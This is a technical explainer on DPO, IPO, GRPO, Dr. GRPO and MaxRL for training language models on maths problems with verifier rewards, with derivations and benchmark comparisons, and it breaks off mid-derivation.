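When a verifier labels the pairs, the correct response always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no finite reward gap gives that outcome a probability of exactly 1, so if the rewards are unbounded, training can keep lowering the loss forever by widening the gap. The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, about 0.1 at 2.2, 0.01 at 4.6 and 0.0001 at 9.2. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows this for reward models. The result carries over to DPO, which uses the same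 loss with the rewards rewritten as log-probabilities.

β therefore no longer sets the target. Under the KL-penalised objective with Δ/β = 9.1, the optimum raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.1% to 90%. Under DPO with β = 0.1, a log-ratio gap of 9.1 is an implied reward gap of only 0.91, and the update still has 57% of its initial strength. Whatever the value of β, further training keeps pushing the probability of the incorrect responses in the pairs towards zero relative to the correct ones. The loss also doesn't determine the split among correct responses, since it can approach zero whether the probabilities of two correct solutions end at 9 to 1 or at 999 to 1. In practice, the learning rate and the stopping point determine how far the policy moves.

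Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, fixes the gap instead. Its loss for one pair is

(h − 1/(2β))²,

which falls until h reaches 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting in methods built on Bradley–Terry. It writes the underlying objective as the average probability of beating a sampled opponent, minus a KL penalty.

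That objective simplifies when each response is judged either correct or incorrect. A comparison between two correct or two incorrect responses counts as a tie, worth ½. If a share q of the opponents is correct, a correct response scores 1 − q/2 on average and an incorrect one scores (1 − q)/2. The difference is ½ for every q. IPO therefore has the same target as KL-penalised training with a reward gap of ½, and raising the pass rate from 1% to a target of 90% requires a β of about 0.074.

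### How both responses can become less likely

DPO and IPO both depend only on the difference between two log-ratios, so the preferred response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. Training on that pair could end in either of these ways:

| | Start | Outcome A | Outcome B |
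|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Rejected wrong answer | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| All other wrong answers | 79% | 88% | 99.4% |
| Log-ratio gap h | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The two outcomes have the same loss, but the pass rate in A is twenty times the pass rate in B. Outcome B also lowers the chance that a group of 16 contains a correct response in the next round, from 15% to about 8%, so the prompt yields a pair about half as often. If the model were already right 90% of the time, the damage would usually be small, because most of the probability lost by one correct response could go to other correct responses. At a 1% pass rate, nearly all the other responses that could gain that probability are wrong.

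Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. One reason is that a fixed set of pairs leaves out responses that may gain probability, such as the other wrong answers in the table. Sampling new pairs throughout training does not remove the mismatch. They advise choosing checkpoints by measured win rate rather than loss. With a verifier, the natural substitute for win rate is the pass rate on held-out prompts, which is easy to measure.

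Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect *likelihood displacement* and produced it with one prompt and single-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. These figures are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs. With Gemma-2B, the preferred token's probability fell by only about 0.2 in each of two such tests. The effect also occurred with IPO.

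Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. It multiplies an internal state by a vector for each token, and the products determine the probabilities. Raising "No" and lowering "Never" moves the state along the difference between two similar vectors. What the vectors share cancels out, and the score of a third token that lies further in the remaining direction may rise more than the score of "No". The same can happen with longer responses when the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are close.

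This is a particular concern for mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a single line. Razin and colleagues did not test it on mathematics. In their larger experiment, which was on safety, DPO on pairs whose preferred response was a refusal cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar representations prevented the drop.

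### What the remedies add to the loss

Several methods keep DPO's pairs but constrain the probability of the correct response. To compare them, we define r⁺ = β log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) and r⁻ = β log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)), so DPO's loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* adds a multiple of −log π(y⁺), the loss used in ordinary supervised training, which grows whenever the correct response's probability falls. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this term with DPO on regularly refreshed responses and saw no benefit, but in their runs the log-probabilities of the preferred responses had not fallen much even without it. Razin and colleagues found that a term of this kind preserved refusals less well than filtering out pairs of similar responses.

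In 2024, Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss only when the policy gives the correct response less probability than the reference model does.

Cal-DPO, from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, adds two squared terms to a Bradley–Terry loss on h:

(log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − 1/(2β))² + (log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)) + 1/(2β))².

These methods try to multiply the correct response's probability by exp(1/(2β)) and divide the incorrect response's probability by the same factor. They limit the gap between the two, as IPO does, and also set a target for each. But equal factors are a poor fit when correct responses are rare. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148, which would raise a correct answer's probability from 1% to 148%, an impossible value. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 90% in the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of correct responses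 by 90 and divides that of incorrect ones by only about 10.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, leave the shape of the loss alone and replace the difference r⁺ − r⁻ with

min(r⁺, −αr⁻),

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss now depends only on whichever side is lagging. For the example above, with β = 0.1 and α = 1, outcome A has a loss of 0.59 and outcome B a loss of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 at the start. Gradient descent would therefore move away from outcome B.

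Sun and colleagues also compared most of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. They sampled eight responses per problem, built a fixed set of pairs and trained for two passes.

| Training | Average over five maths benchmarks | AIME 2024 problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.0% | 7 |
| DPO | 41.0% | 2 |
| IPO | 43.1% | 3 |
| Cal-DPO | 43.6% | 6 |
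| DPO-Positive | 44.9% | 7 |
| BPO | 46.7% | 9 |

DPO raised the average score by six points, but on AIME, the hardest benchmark, it reduced the number of problems solved from seven to two out of 30. The methods that protect the correct response mostly avoided that fall. We would expect this if displacement does the most damage where correct responses are rare, though 30 problems is a small sample. Seven AIME problems also account for 4.7 points of BPO's 5.7-point lead over DPO, and BPO scored eight points lower than DPO on one of the other four benchmarks.

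The BPO result in the table also uses a hinge loss, which becomes flat once the margin is large enough, instead of DPO's logistic loss. With the logistic loss, BPO averaged 44.5%, about the same as a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning (44.4%).

The gains look larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where DPO averaged 18.8% and BPO 28.9%, but the DPO baseline may have been weak. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it scored 44.6% and BPO scored 50.6%. Lanchantin and colleagues reached 53.7% by training the same Llama model with plain DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The comparison is rough because the training data and sampling settings differed, but careful tuning of DPO may matter as much as the choice of remedy.

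### Does it matter which response is correct?

The procedure assumes that the model learns from the verifier's correctness labels. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by training on all four combinations: correct preferred to incorrect, correct to correct, incorrect to incorrect, and incorrect to correct. The pairs came from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model and covered the same 3,500 mathematics problems for every combination. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, which averaged about 71.1% on mathematics benchmarks beforehand.

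All four versions improved it, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual arrangement, preferring a correct response over an incorrect one, did best, and preferring one incorrect response over another did worst. Even reversing the labels, so that the model was trained to prefer incorrect responses over correct ones, helped. On science questions the four scores were closer still, from 56.6% to 57.3%, and slightly higher when the rejected response was incorrect.

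Lee and colleagues conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. In a separate experiment, a judge model rated how well each step followed from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose two responses differed most in this rating worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

That explanation does not fit the reversed labels well, unless the wrong responses happened to contain better reasoning. All four runs may have improved because of something they shared, such as practice on a related model's solutions. The 1.1-point spread is also small, and the paper gives no error bars for it. The starting model already solved 91% of MATH problems and 61% of AIME 2024 problems, so it had limited room to improve and its correct responses were not rare.

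The result is therefore little evidence about prompts with a 1% pass rate, where the typical wrong response may be much further from a solution. But it does weaken the common inference that if a model improves after training on verified pairs, the verdicts caused the improvement. A run with reversed or shuffled labels would be a useful control.

### Choosing pairs when correct responses are few

A group with K correct responses out of N allows K(N − K) pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. If only one response in 16 is correct, there are 15 pairs, and all of them have the same preferred response, even if it was correct by luck. Using more pairs per group may not help much. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged the loss over every possible pair and got about the same performance as with a single random pair.

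A designer can still choose which incorrect response to reject. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, choose "the response with the most errors". Judging by their account of repeated mistakes, this seems to mean a response with the most frequent wrong answer. Suppose that one of 16 responses is correct, nine share a wrong answer, and the other six are wrong in different ways. If training eliminated the shared answer and the probabilities of the other responses rose in proportion, the pass rate would rise from 6% to 14%. Eliminating one of the six isolated mistakes instead would raise it to less than 7%.

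Using the most convincing wrong response as the rejected one is also risky. It may follow the correct solution closely until one bad step, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses were the most likely to lower the probability of both. No experiment described here measures this trade-off on hard mathematics problems.

Ma and colleagues also give harder problems more weight by scaling the log-ratio gap inside the loss. In their setting, the multiplier is 1.94 for a problem with one correct response in 16 and 1.06 for a problem with eight. The effect was small. The MATH-500 score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO rose from 55.8% to 57.6%, a gain of nine problems, while the score of a smaller model trained with IPO fell slightly.

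When none of the 16 responses is correct, Ma and colleagues use the dataset's reference solution as the preferred response. This lets them keep the prompt for training, but the preferred and rejected responses then often differ in style as well as correctness, and DPO can widen the gap between them by teaching the model the style. The model's own correct responses worked better than reference solutions when the two were compared directly. The researchers also report that their approach may not work well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which failed so many problems that they had to rely heavily on reference solutions. The approach is therefore least dependable when correct responses are rare.

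The alternative is to skip prompts whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, as Lanchantin and colleagues did with roughly half of their mathematics prompts in each batch. Sampling from the skipped prompts again in later rounds helps. With groups of 16 responses, about 80% of prompts at a 1% pass rate would have produced at least one pair after ten rounds, even if the model had not improved. A fixed dataset built from one round of sampling would have pairs for only 15% of those prompts.

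### Fixed pairs, fresh pairs and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues compared several versions of DPO with GRPO, which uses the whole group of responses instead of a single pair. In the offline version of DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses before training began. In the semi-online versions, they updated the model that wrote the responses every 100 or every 10 training steps, and in the online version they updated it after every step. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The scores are averages over 50 responses per test problem.

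| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Fresh responses gave DPO about five more points on MATH-500 than fixed ones. The differences among the last four rows are mostly within the standard errors, which are about 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 4 to 5 on AMC. Refreshing the responses more often than every 100 steps made little difference, as did using groups instead of pairs.

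The similarity is less surprising when one writes out the updates. Let D be the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses in a group minus the average gradient of the incorrect ones. REINFORCE, with the other responses' average reward as its baseline, gives an update of

K(N − K) / (N(N − 1)) × D.

When the policy equals the reference model, DPO with one random pair gives (β/2) × D on average, which has the same direction as REINFORCE's update but a different weight. REINFORCE gives a group with eight successes in 16 about four times the weight of a group with one, while DPO weights them equally. Counting the groups that produce no pair, DPO gives a prompt with a 50% pass rate about seven times the weight of a prompt at 1%, compared with 25 times under the plain average-reward objective. Pairing thus gives rare successes more relative weight without setting a larger reward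 for them. This holds only near the reference model, because DPO's weight shrinks as the implied reward gap grows.

DPO needs only two responses in memory for each update, and many machines can generate responses in parallel between updates. It can also learn from responses that the current policy did not generate, so a designer could keep a rare correct response and reuse it in later rounds. The weaker offline results are a reason not to rely on old responses alone. DPO was also harder to keep stable. Runs suddenly diverged until the researchers changed an optimiser setting, and some collapsed to very short responses when the researchers left the reference model fixed.

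Training on pairs did not stop the loss of variety either. The entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell sharply under both GRPO and DPO with fresh responses, and an entropy bonus did not reliably prevent this. Lanchantin and colleagues report average accuracy but not pass@k, so their results do not show whether either method lost rare solutions as its average accuracy rose.

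## How does GRPO set the worth of a correct response?

When there are only two reward levels, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) values a correct response according to how many responses in its group were correct. A correct response counts for more when fewer of the others are correct. This value replaces the reward the designer chose for correct responses, so that choice has no effect.

### One step, from sampling to update

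DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method before it, PPO, trains a second network called a critic to predict how much reward a response will earn. GRPO drops the critic and compares each response with the others in its group. One step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm takes a batch of prompts and samples N responses to each from the current policy.
2. The verifier scores every response.
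3. Within each group, the algorithm subtracts the mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage, which applies to all of its tokens.
4. The algorithm updates the model's parameters with these advantages, in some versions under a KL penalty.

If the algorithm takes several gradient steps on the same responses, the policy drifts away from the one that generated them. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and it *clips* that ratio. For example, with a clipping range of 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct response more than 20% above its old value doesn't increase the objective further. On the first gradient step, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the update is the REINFORCE formula with GRPO's advantages, apart from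 a division by response length that many implementations add.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, took one gradient step per batch and set β to 0.04. It used a learned reward model to score the responses. The arithmetic is much simpler with a verifier that returns only 0 or 1.

### The advantages when rewards are 0 or 1

Let p̂ = K/N be the share of correct responses in the group, which is also the mean reward. A correct response lies 1 − p̂ above the mean and an incorrect one lies p̂ below it, so the variance is

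p̂(1−p̂)² + (1−p̂)p̂² = p̂(1−p̂).

Dividing each distance by the standard deviation, √(p̂(1−p̂)), gives the two advantages:

- correct: **√((1−p̂)/p̂)**
- incorrect: **−√(p̂/(1−p̂))**

With one correct response in eight, p̂ is 0.125. The correct response gets √7, about +2.65, and each of the seven incorrect ones gets −1/√7, about −0.38. With seven correct in eight, each correct response gets about +0.38 and the single incorrect one gets about −2.65.

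| Correct responses, of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Gap between the two | Size of the group's update | Size without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

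*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group sum to zero for any mix of correct and incorrect responses. With one correct response in a group of eight, the seven negative advantages add up to −2.65 and the positive one is +2.65. A lone correct response gets a larger advantage in a larger group, such as +7.94 in a group of 64.

The fifth column shows how hard the group as a whole pushes on the model. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update from a mixed group is exactly

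(√(K(N−K)) / N) × D,

where D is again the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. It is largest for an even split, so a group with one success in eight moves the model less than a group with four, even though its one correct response has a far larger advantage.

GRPO thus favours hard prompts only in comparison with plain REINFORCE. Under REINFORCE, the average update for a prompt with a 50% success rate is 25 times as large as for one with a 1% success rate. GRPO reduces this ratio to about 13 in groups of 16 responses, and to 5 in very large groups.

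### Why a larger reward changes nothing

Suppose the designer pays a for an incorrect response and a + Δ for a correct one. The mean reward is then a + Δp̂ and the standard deviation is Δ√(p̂(1−p̂)). The advantage of a correct response is

(a + Δ − a − Δp̂) / (Δ√(p̂(1−p̂))) = √((1−p̂)/p̂).

Both a and Δ cancel, so rewards of 1 and 0, 10 and 0, or 1 and −1 all produce the same advantages and the same training run. Most implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact, but the difference is negligible unless the rewards are tiny too.

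A third reward level brings the numbers back. Take a group of eight with one correct response, four incorrect ones that follow the requested format and earn a bonus of 0.1, and three incorrect ones that earn nothing:

| Reward for the correct response | Correct | Incorrect, good format | Incorrect, bad format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.62 | −0.24 | −0.56 |
| 10 | +2.65 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

Raising the top reward from 1 to 10 barely changes the advantage of the correct response, but it nearly erases the difference in advantage between good and bad formatting.

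When all eight responses are wrong but four follow the format, the bonus is the only difference in reward, so those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. Formatting then drives as strong an update as correctness would in a group with four right and four wrong answers, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.001. On hard prompts, where most groups are all wrong, a bonus meant to have a small effect can supply most of the training signal. The same arithmetic applies to any graded reward scheme.

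The size of the reward also matters if the designer removes the division. The advantage is then the reward minus the mean, so a reward of 10 instead of 1 makes the update ten times as large. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so it cancels most of a change that affects all prompts equally. But a KL penalty does not grow with the reward, so without the division the ratio Δ/β again determines the target.

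Standard GRPO keeps the division and applies a KL penalty outside the advantage, so the reward gap Δ still cancels but β does not. The penalty is weighed against the standardised gap, 1/√(p̂(1−p̂)), which is never below 2. Raising the reward for correct answers does not change this balance, so the designer must change β instead. Some methods subtract the penalty from each reward before standardising. Responses then receive many different rewards, and the ratio Δ/β matters there too.

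### What GRPO maximises

The advantages determine the size of each update. Davis and Recht (2025) prove in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, for 0/1 rewards, choosing the advantages also amounts to choosing a function of the pass rate to maximise.

Their theorem covers any method in which a response's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and on s, the number of correct responses among the other N − 1. Call the advantage b(s) if the response is correct and a(s) if it is incorrect. On average, the update then equals the gradient of some function h(p), whose slope is

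h′(p) = the average of b(s) − a(s),

taken over the values of s that N − 1 independent responses with pass rate p would produce. If a correct response always gets a higher advantage than an incorrect one would have got in its place, h increases with p.

The proof takes one response and holds the others fixed:

1. The other responses determine s, and the chosen response is independent of them. Its advantage is therefore one of two known numbers, b(s) or a(s).
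2. Since π∇log π = ∇π, the expected value of its advantage times ∇log π is b(s) times the gradient of the probability of being correct, plus a(s) times the gradient of the probability of being incorrect.
3. Those two probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients are ∇p and −∇p. The expected value is (b(s) − a(s))∇p.
4. Averaging over s gives h′(p)∇p, which by the chain rule is the gradient of h(p).

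For REINFORCE with 0/1 rewards, b is 1 and a is 0 for every s. The slope is 1 everywhere and h is the pass rate p itself.

Another simple method averages the log-probability gradients of the correct responses and skips the group if there are none. The slope of its objective in p is (1 − (1−p)^N)/p. For large N, this is close to 1/p, the slope of log p.

For GRPO, the formulas above give b(s) and a(s), with K = s + 1 if the response is correct and K = s if it is not. As the group grows, their difference approaches 1/√(p(1−p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p.

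The slope says how much a small gain in pass rate counts. The last two columns compare a gain at a 1% pass rate with an equal gain at 50%:

| Method | Function maximised with large groups | Relative weight at 1%, large groups | Relative weight at 1%, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 5 | 1.9 |
| Averaging over successes | log p | 50 | 7.4 |

The arcsine overstates GRPO's effect on hard prompts at ordinary group sizes. When p is very small, the other responses in the group are almost always wrong, so s is 0, and a correct response would get √(N−1) while an incorrect one would get 0. As p falls, the slope therefore levels off at √(N−1), about 3.9 for N = 16, while the arcsine's slope keeps rising. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs a group of 69 to get 95% of the update that the large-group theory predicts, while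 a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11.

For a single prompt, the choice of h doesn't change the goal, since every increasing function of p is highest at p = 1. With many prompts and one set of parameters, h determines which prompts get priority when the model can't improve on all of them at once.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues independently derived GRPO's arcsine objective and point to its history in statistics. The share of successes in N trials is a noisier estimate of the success rate p when p is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%. Applying 2 arcsin √ to that share makes the variance about 1/N for nearly any p, and statisticians have used this transformation for that purpose since the first half of the twentieth century. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider it an open question whether equal noise in the estimates also makes training more stable.

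### Adding a KL penalty

The theorem leaves out the KL penalty, as do many implementations, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) works out what GRPO would converge to with a penalty.

Mroueh treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the algorithm computes the advantages from the latest policy's pass rate and then finds the best policy for those advantages under the KL penalty. That policy is a tilted distribution, as in ordinary KL-penalised training, except that the gap is now 1/√(p(1−p)) instead of a fixed Δ. With p₀ for the reference model's pass rate and pₙ for the pass rate after round n, Mroueh's result can be written as

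**logit(pₙ) = logit(p₀) + 1 / (β√(pₙ₋₁(1−pₙ₋₁))).**

Mroueh adds a small constant under the root so the formula still works at pass rates of 0 and 1. The last term is always positive, so any fixed point, a pass rate that the formula maps to itself, is higher than p₀. A prompt that the reference model never solves keeps a pass rate of zero.

Under a strong penalty the pass rate can overshoot. Starting from 1% with β = 5, the formula gives 7.0% after one round, then 2.2%, 3.8% and 2.8%, and it settles near 3.1%. At 1% the standardised gap is large, which produces a big jump. At 7% the gap is smaller, and because every round tilts the original reference model and not the latest policy, most of the gain disappears again. Mroueh shows that the rounds settle at a nearby fixed point p* if β exceeds roughly

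|2p* − 1| / (2√(p*(1−p*))).

For the pass rate to settle at the fixed point of 3.1%, β must exceed 2.7. If the prompt starts at a pass rate of 0.1%, the fixed point is about 0.9% and β would have to exceed 5.3, so with β = 5 the pass rate keeps jumping between high and low values.

Developers use much smaller values of β, at which the formula predicts near-certain success. Even at β = 1, a prompt that starts at a 1% success rate reaches 99.6% after one round, whereas an ordinary reward gap of 1 would give a target of only 2.7%. At β = 0.1, the formula's last term is at least 20, which is enough to take a prompt from 0.1% to above 99.99%.

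Mroueh's experiment shows how far a real run can be from this prediction. It used GRPO with β = 0.1 and groups of 16 to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. After one pass through the training set, the average pass rate on the 1,319 test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. The pass rate hardly changed on questions that the starting model never solved, as the formula predicts. On some other questions it rose quickly to 100%, and on some it went up and down.

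Mroueh attributes the remaining distance from the fixed points to statistical and computational errors. The formula also assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, while the run took ten gradient steps per batch and then sampled new responses. The sampling temperature was 0.1, which makes a model choose its most probable token nearly every time. The 16 responses in a group were therefore probably similar, and few groups would have contained both successes and failures. The recursion is informative about where GRPO would end up, but it is of little use for predicting how far a run of realistic length will get.

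### Should GRPO divide by the standard deviation?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the group's standard deviation is a mistake. Their version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage. With one correct response in eight, the advantage is +0.875 for the correct response and −0.125 for each incorrect one.

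They object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, because rewards on those questions vary little. They call this a difficulty bias. Reinforcement learning often standardises advantages, but usually over a whole batch, so the scaling is the same for every question. If the aim is to maximise the average pass rate, the gradient should include neither this division nor GRPO's division by response length.

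Dividing by length also changes how strongly each token is reinforced or penalized. Suppose two incorrect responses each have an advantage of −0.38, but one has 500 tokens and the other has 5,000. Each token in the longer response gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in the shorter one gets. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for failure by writing more. Among correct responses, shorter ones get more reinforcement per token.

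Liu and colleagues also drop the KL penalty. They argue that the penalty normally keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier isn't limited to such text. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems. GRPO's responses kept growing longer even after its reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. But Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards. Its clearest benefit was in length, and the more obvious cause of this is removing the division by length. The experiment is therefore good evidence against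 dividing by length but weak evidence against dividing by the standard deviation.

GRPO's updates are biased estimates of the gradient of the average pass rate, but Davis and Recht's theorem shows that they are, on average, the exact gradient of a different function. This bias is not necessarily a defect, because a designer who cares more about gains on hard prompts may prefer that function. Some researchers think that even GRPO gives rare successes too little weight.

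The division has a moderate effect on a real set of problems. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with pass rates measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total update with the division, compared with 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

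The same simulation suggests that dividing by the standard deviation can help with hard prompts. After 150 steps, the quarter of the prompts that started hardest had an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not interfere with another. The standard deviation is also at most 0.5, so dividing by it makes every update at least twice as large, and part of the improvement may come from the larger steps.

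Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a theoretical argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation. The pass rate p follows a curve as the parameters change, and a gradient step is safe only while that curve stays close to a straight line. They prove, for a simplified model, an upper bound on the curvature that is proportional to p(1−p). Prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1 therefore tolerate longer steps, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the steps for those prompts.

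From this they derive a better guarantee on convergence speed for GRPO than for REINFORCE. It requires the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, to be below 0.4. A prompt with a 20% or 80% pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.4. Developers commonly keep only prompts in the 20–80% range. The theorem would then give GRPO no advantage until the model had mastered many of those prompts. The proof also assumes that each question has a single correct response and that training on one prompt doesn't affect another. In their runs, the gradients of different prompts were nearly independent at first but became increasingly linked.

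Their experiments fit the idea that the division helps when pass rates vary widely. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and groups of eight, GRPO and REINFORCE performed similarly for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO led in training accuracy by about 3 points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones, and the lead then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, three repeated runs showed no clear difference. GRPO led again on a harder training set, but only one run tested this.

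Other evidence suggests that the division is not essential. Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a study by Khatri and colleagues in which REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline was competitive with GRPO. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares six advantage formulas on GSM8K, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, seven repeated runs and groups of four responses. In the main Dr. GRPO run, 69% of groups were entirely correct or entirely incorrect. The paper concludes that learning depends more on whether a method gets any signal from such groups than on the expected size of the gradient. Keeping the division would not provide that signal, since the advantages in these groups are zero either way.

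## Should rare successes count for more than GRPO makes them?

Even under GRPO, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets a smaller average update than one it solves half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) argues that training should maximise the average log success rate across prompts instead of the average success rate, which would reverse that order. Its method, MaxRL, divides by the group's mean reward where GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is a one-line code change.

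The argument starts from supervised learning, where an image classifier learns by maximising the logarithm of p, the probability it gives to the correct label (the cross-entropy objective). Nobody can compute the corresponding probability for a language model that reasons before it answers, because too many reasoning texts lead to the same answer. Researchers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which maximises p instead of log p.

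The analogy with classification is weaker than it looks because cross-entropy has a special advantage when labels are noisy, where a classifier does best by predicting the true probabilities. A maths problem with one right answer has no such probabilities to predict, and both p and log p are highest when the model always answers correctly. The case for log p therefore has to depend on how the model improves during training, before it reaches that point.

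### From log p to dividing by K

For any pass rate above zero,

log p = −Σ (1−p)^k / k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Each (1−p)^k is 1 − pass@k, so taking gradients gives

**∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …**

Maximising log p means improving pass@k for every k, with weights 1/k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. Since ∇pass@k = k(1−p)^(k−1) ∇p, the k-th term contributes (1−p)^(k−1) ∇p to the gradient of log p. At a pass rate of 50%, the first four terms make up 94% of this gradient. At 1%, the first 16 terms make up only 15%, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

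By the chain rule, ∇ log p = ∇p / p, which equals the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over correct responses. MaxRL therefore averages ∇ log π(y | x) over the K successes in a group, the simple method that Davis and Recht's theorem links to log p. REINFORCE sums the same K gradients but divides by N instead of K. Averaged over many groups, the MaxRL estimate is ∇p × (1 − (1−p)^N)/p, which is the series for ∇ log p cut off after N terms.

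A larger group makes REINFORCE less noisy without changing its objective. In MaxRL, a larger group also moves the objective from p towards log p.

To reduce noise, MaxRL subtracts the average gradient of all N responses, which is zero in expectation. The advantage becomes (r − p̂)/p̂, where r is the 0/1 reward and p̂ = K/N is the fraction of responses that are correct. The implementation skips groups with no correct responses, so the series loses one term.

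The table compares the advantages in a group of 16 responses when only one is correct. The last two columns show the size of the whole group's update as a multiple of the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect responses.

| Method | Correct response | Each incorrect response | Group update, 1 success in 16 | Group update, 8 in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | +0.94 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
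| GRPO | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| MaxRL | +15 | −1 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Under MaxRL, a group with one success moves the model almost twice as far as a group with eight, but under the other two methods it moves the model less than a group with eight does.

### What the weights do to a hard prompt

With large groups, the weight w(p) that multiplies ∇p is 1 for REINFORCE, 1/√(p(1−p)) for GRPO and 1/p for MaxRL. At p = 0.01, these weights are about 1, 10 and 100. But ∇p is small for a hard prompt, so even a weight of 100 does not produce a very large update.

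The softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, shows why. Suppose the model has one adjustable score z for being correct, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1−p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Multiplying by the three weights gives the change in z:

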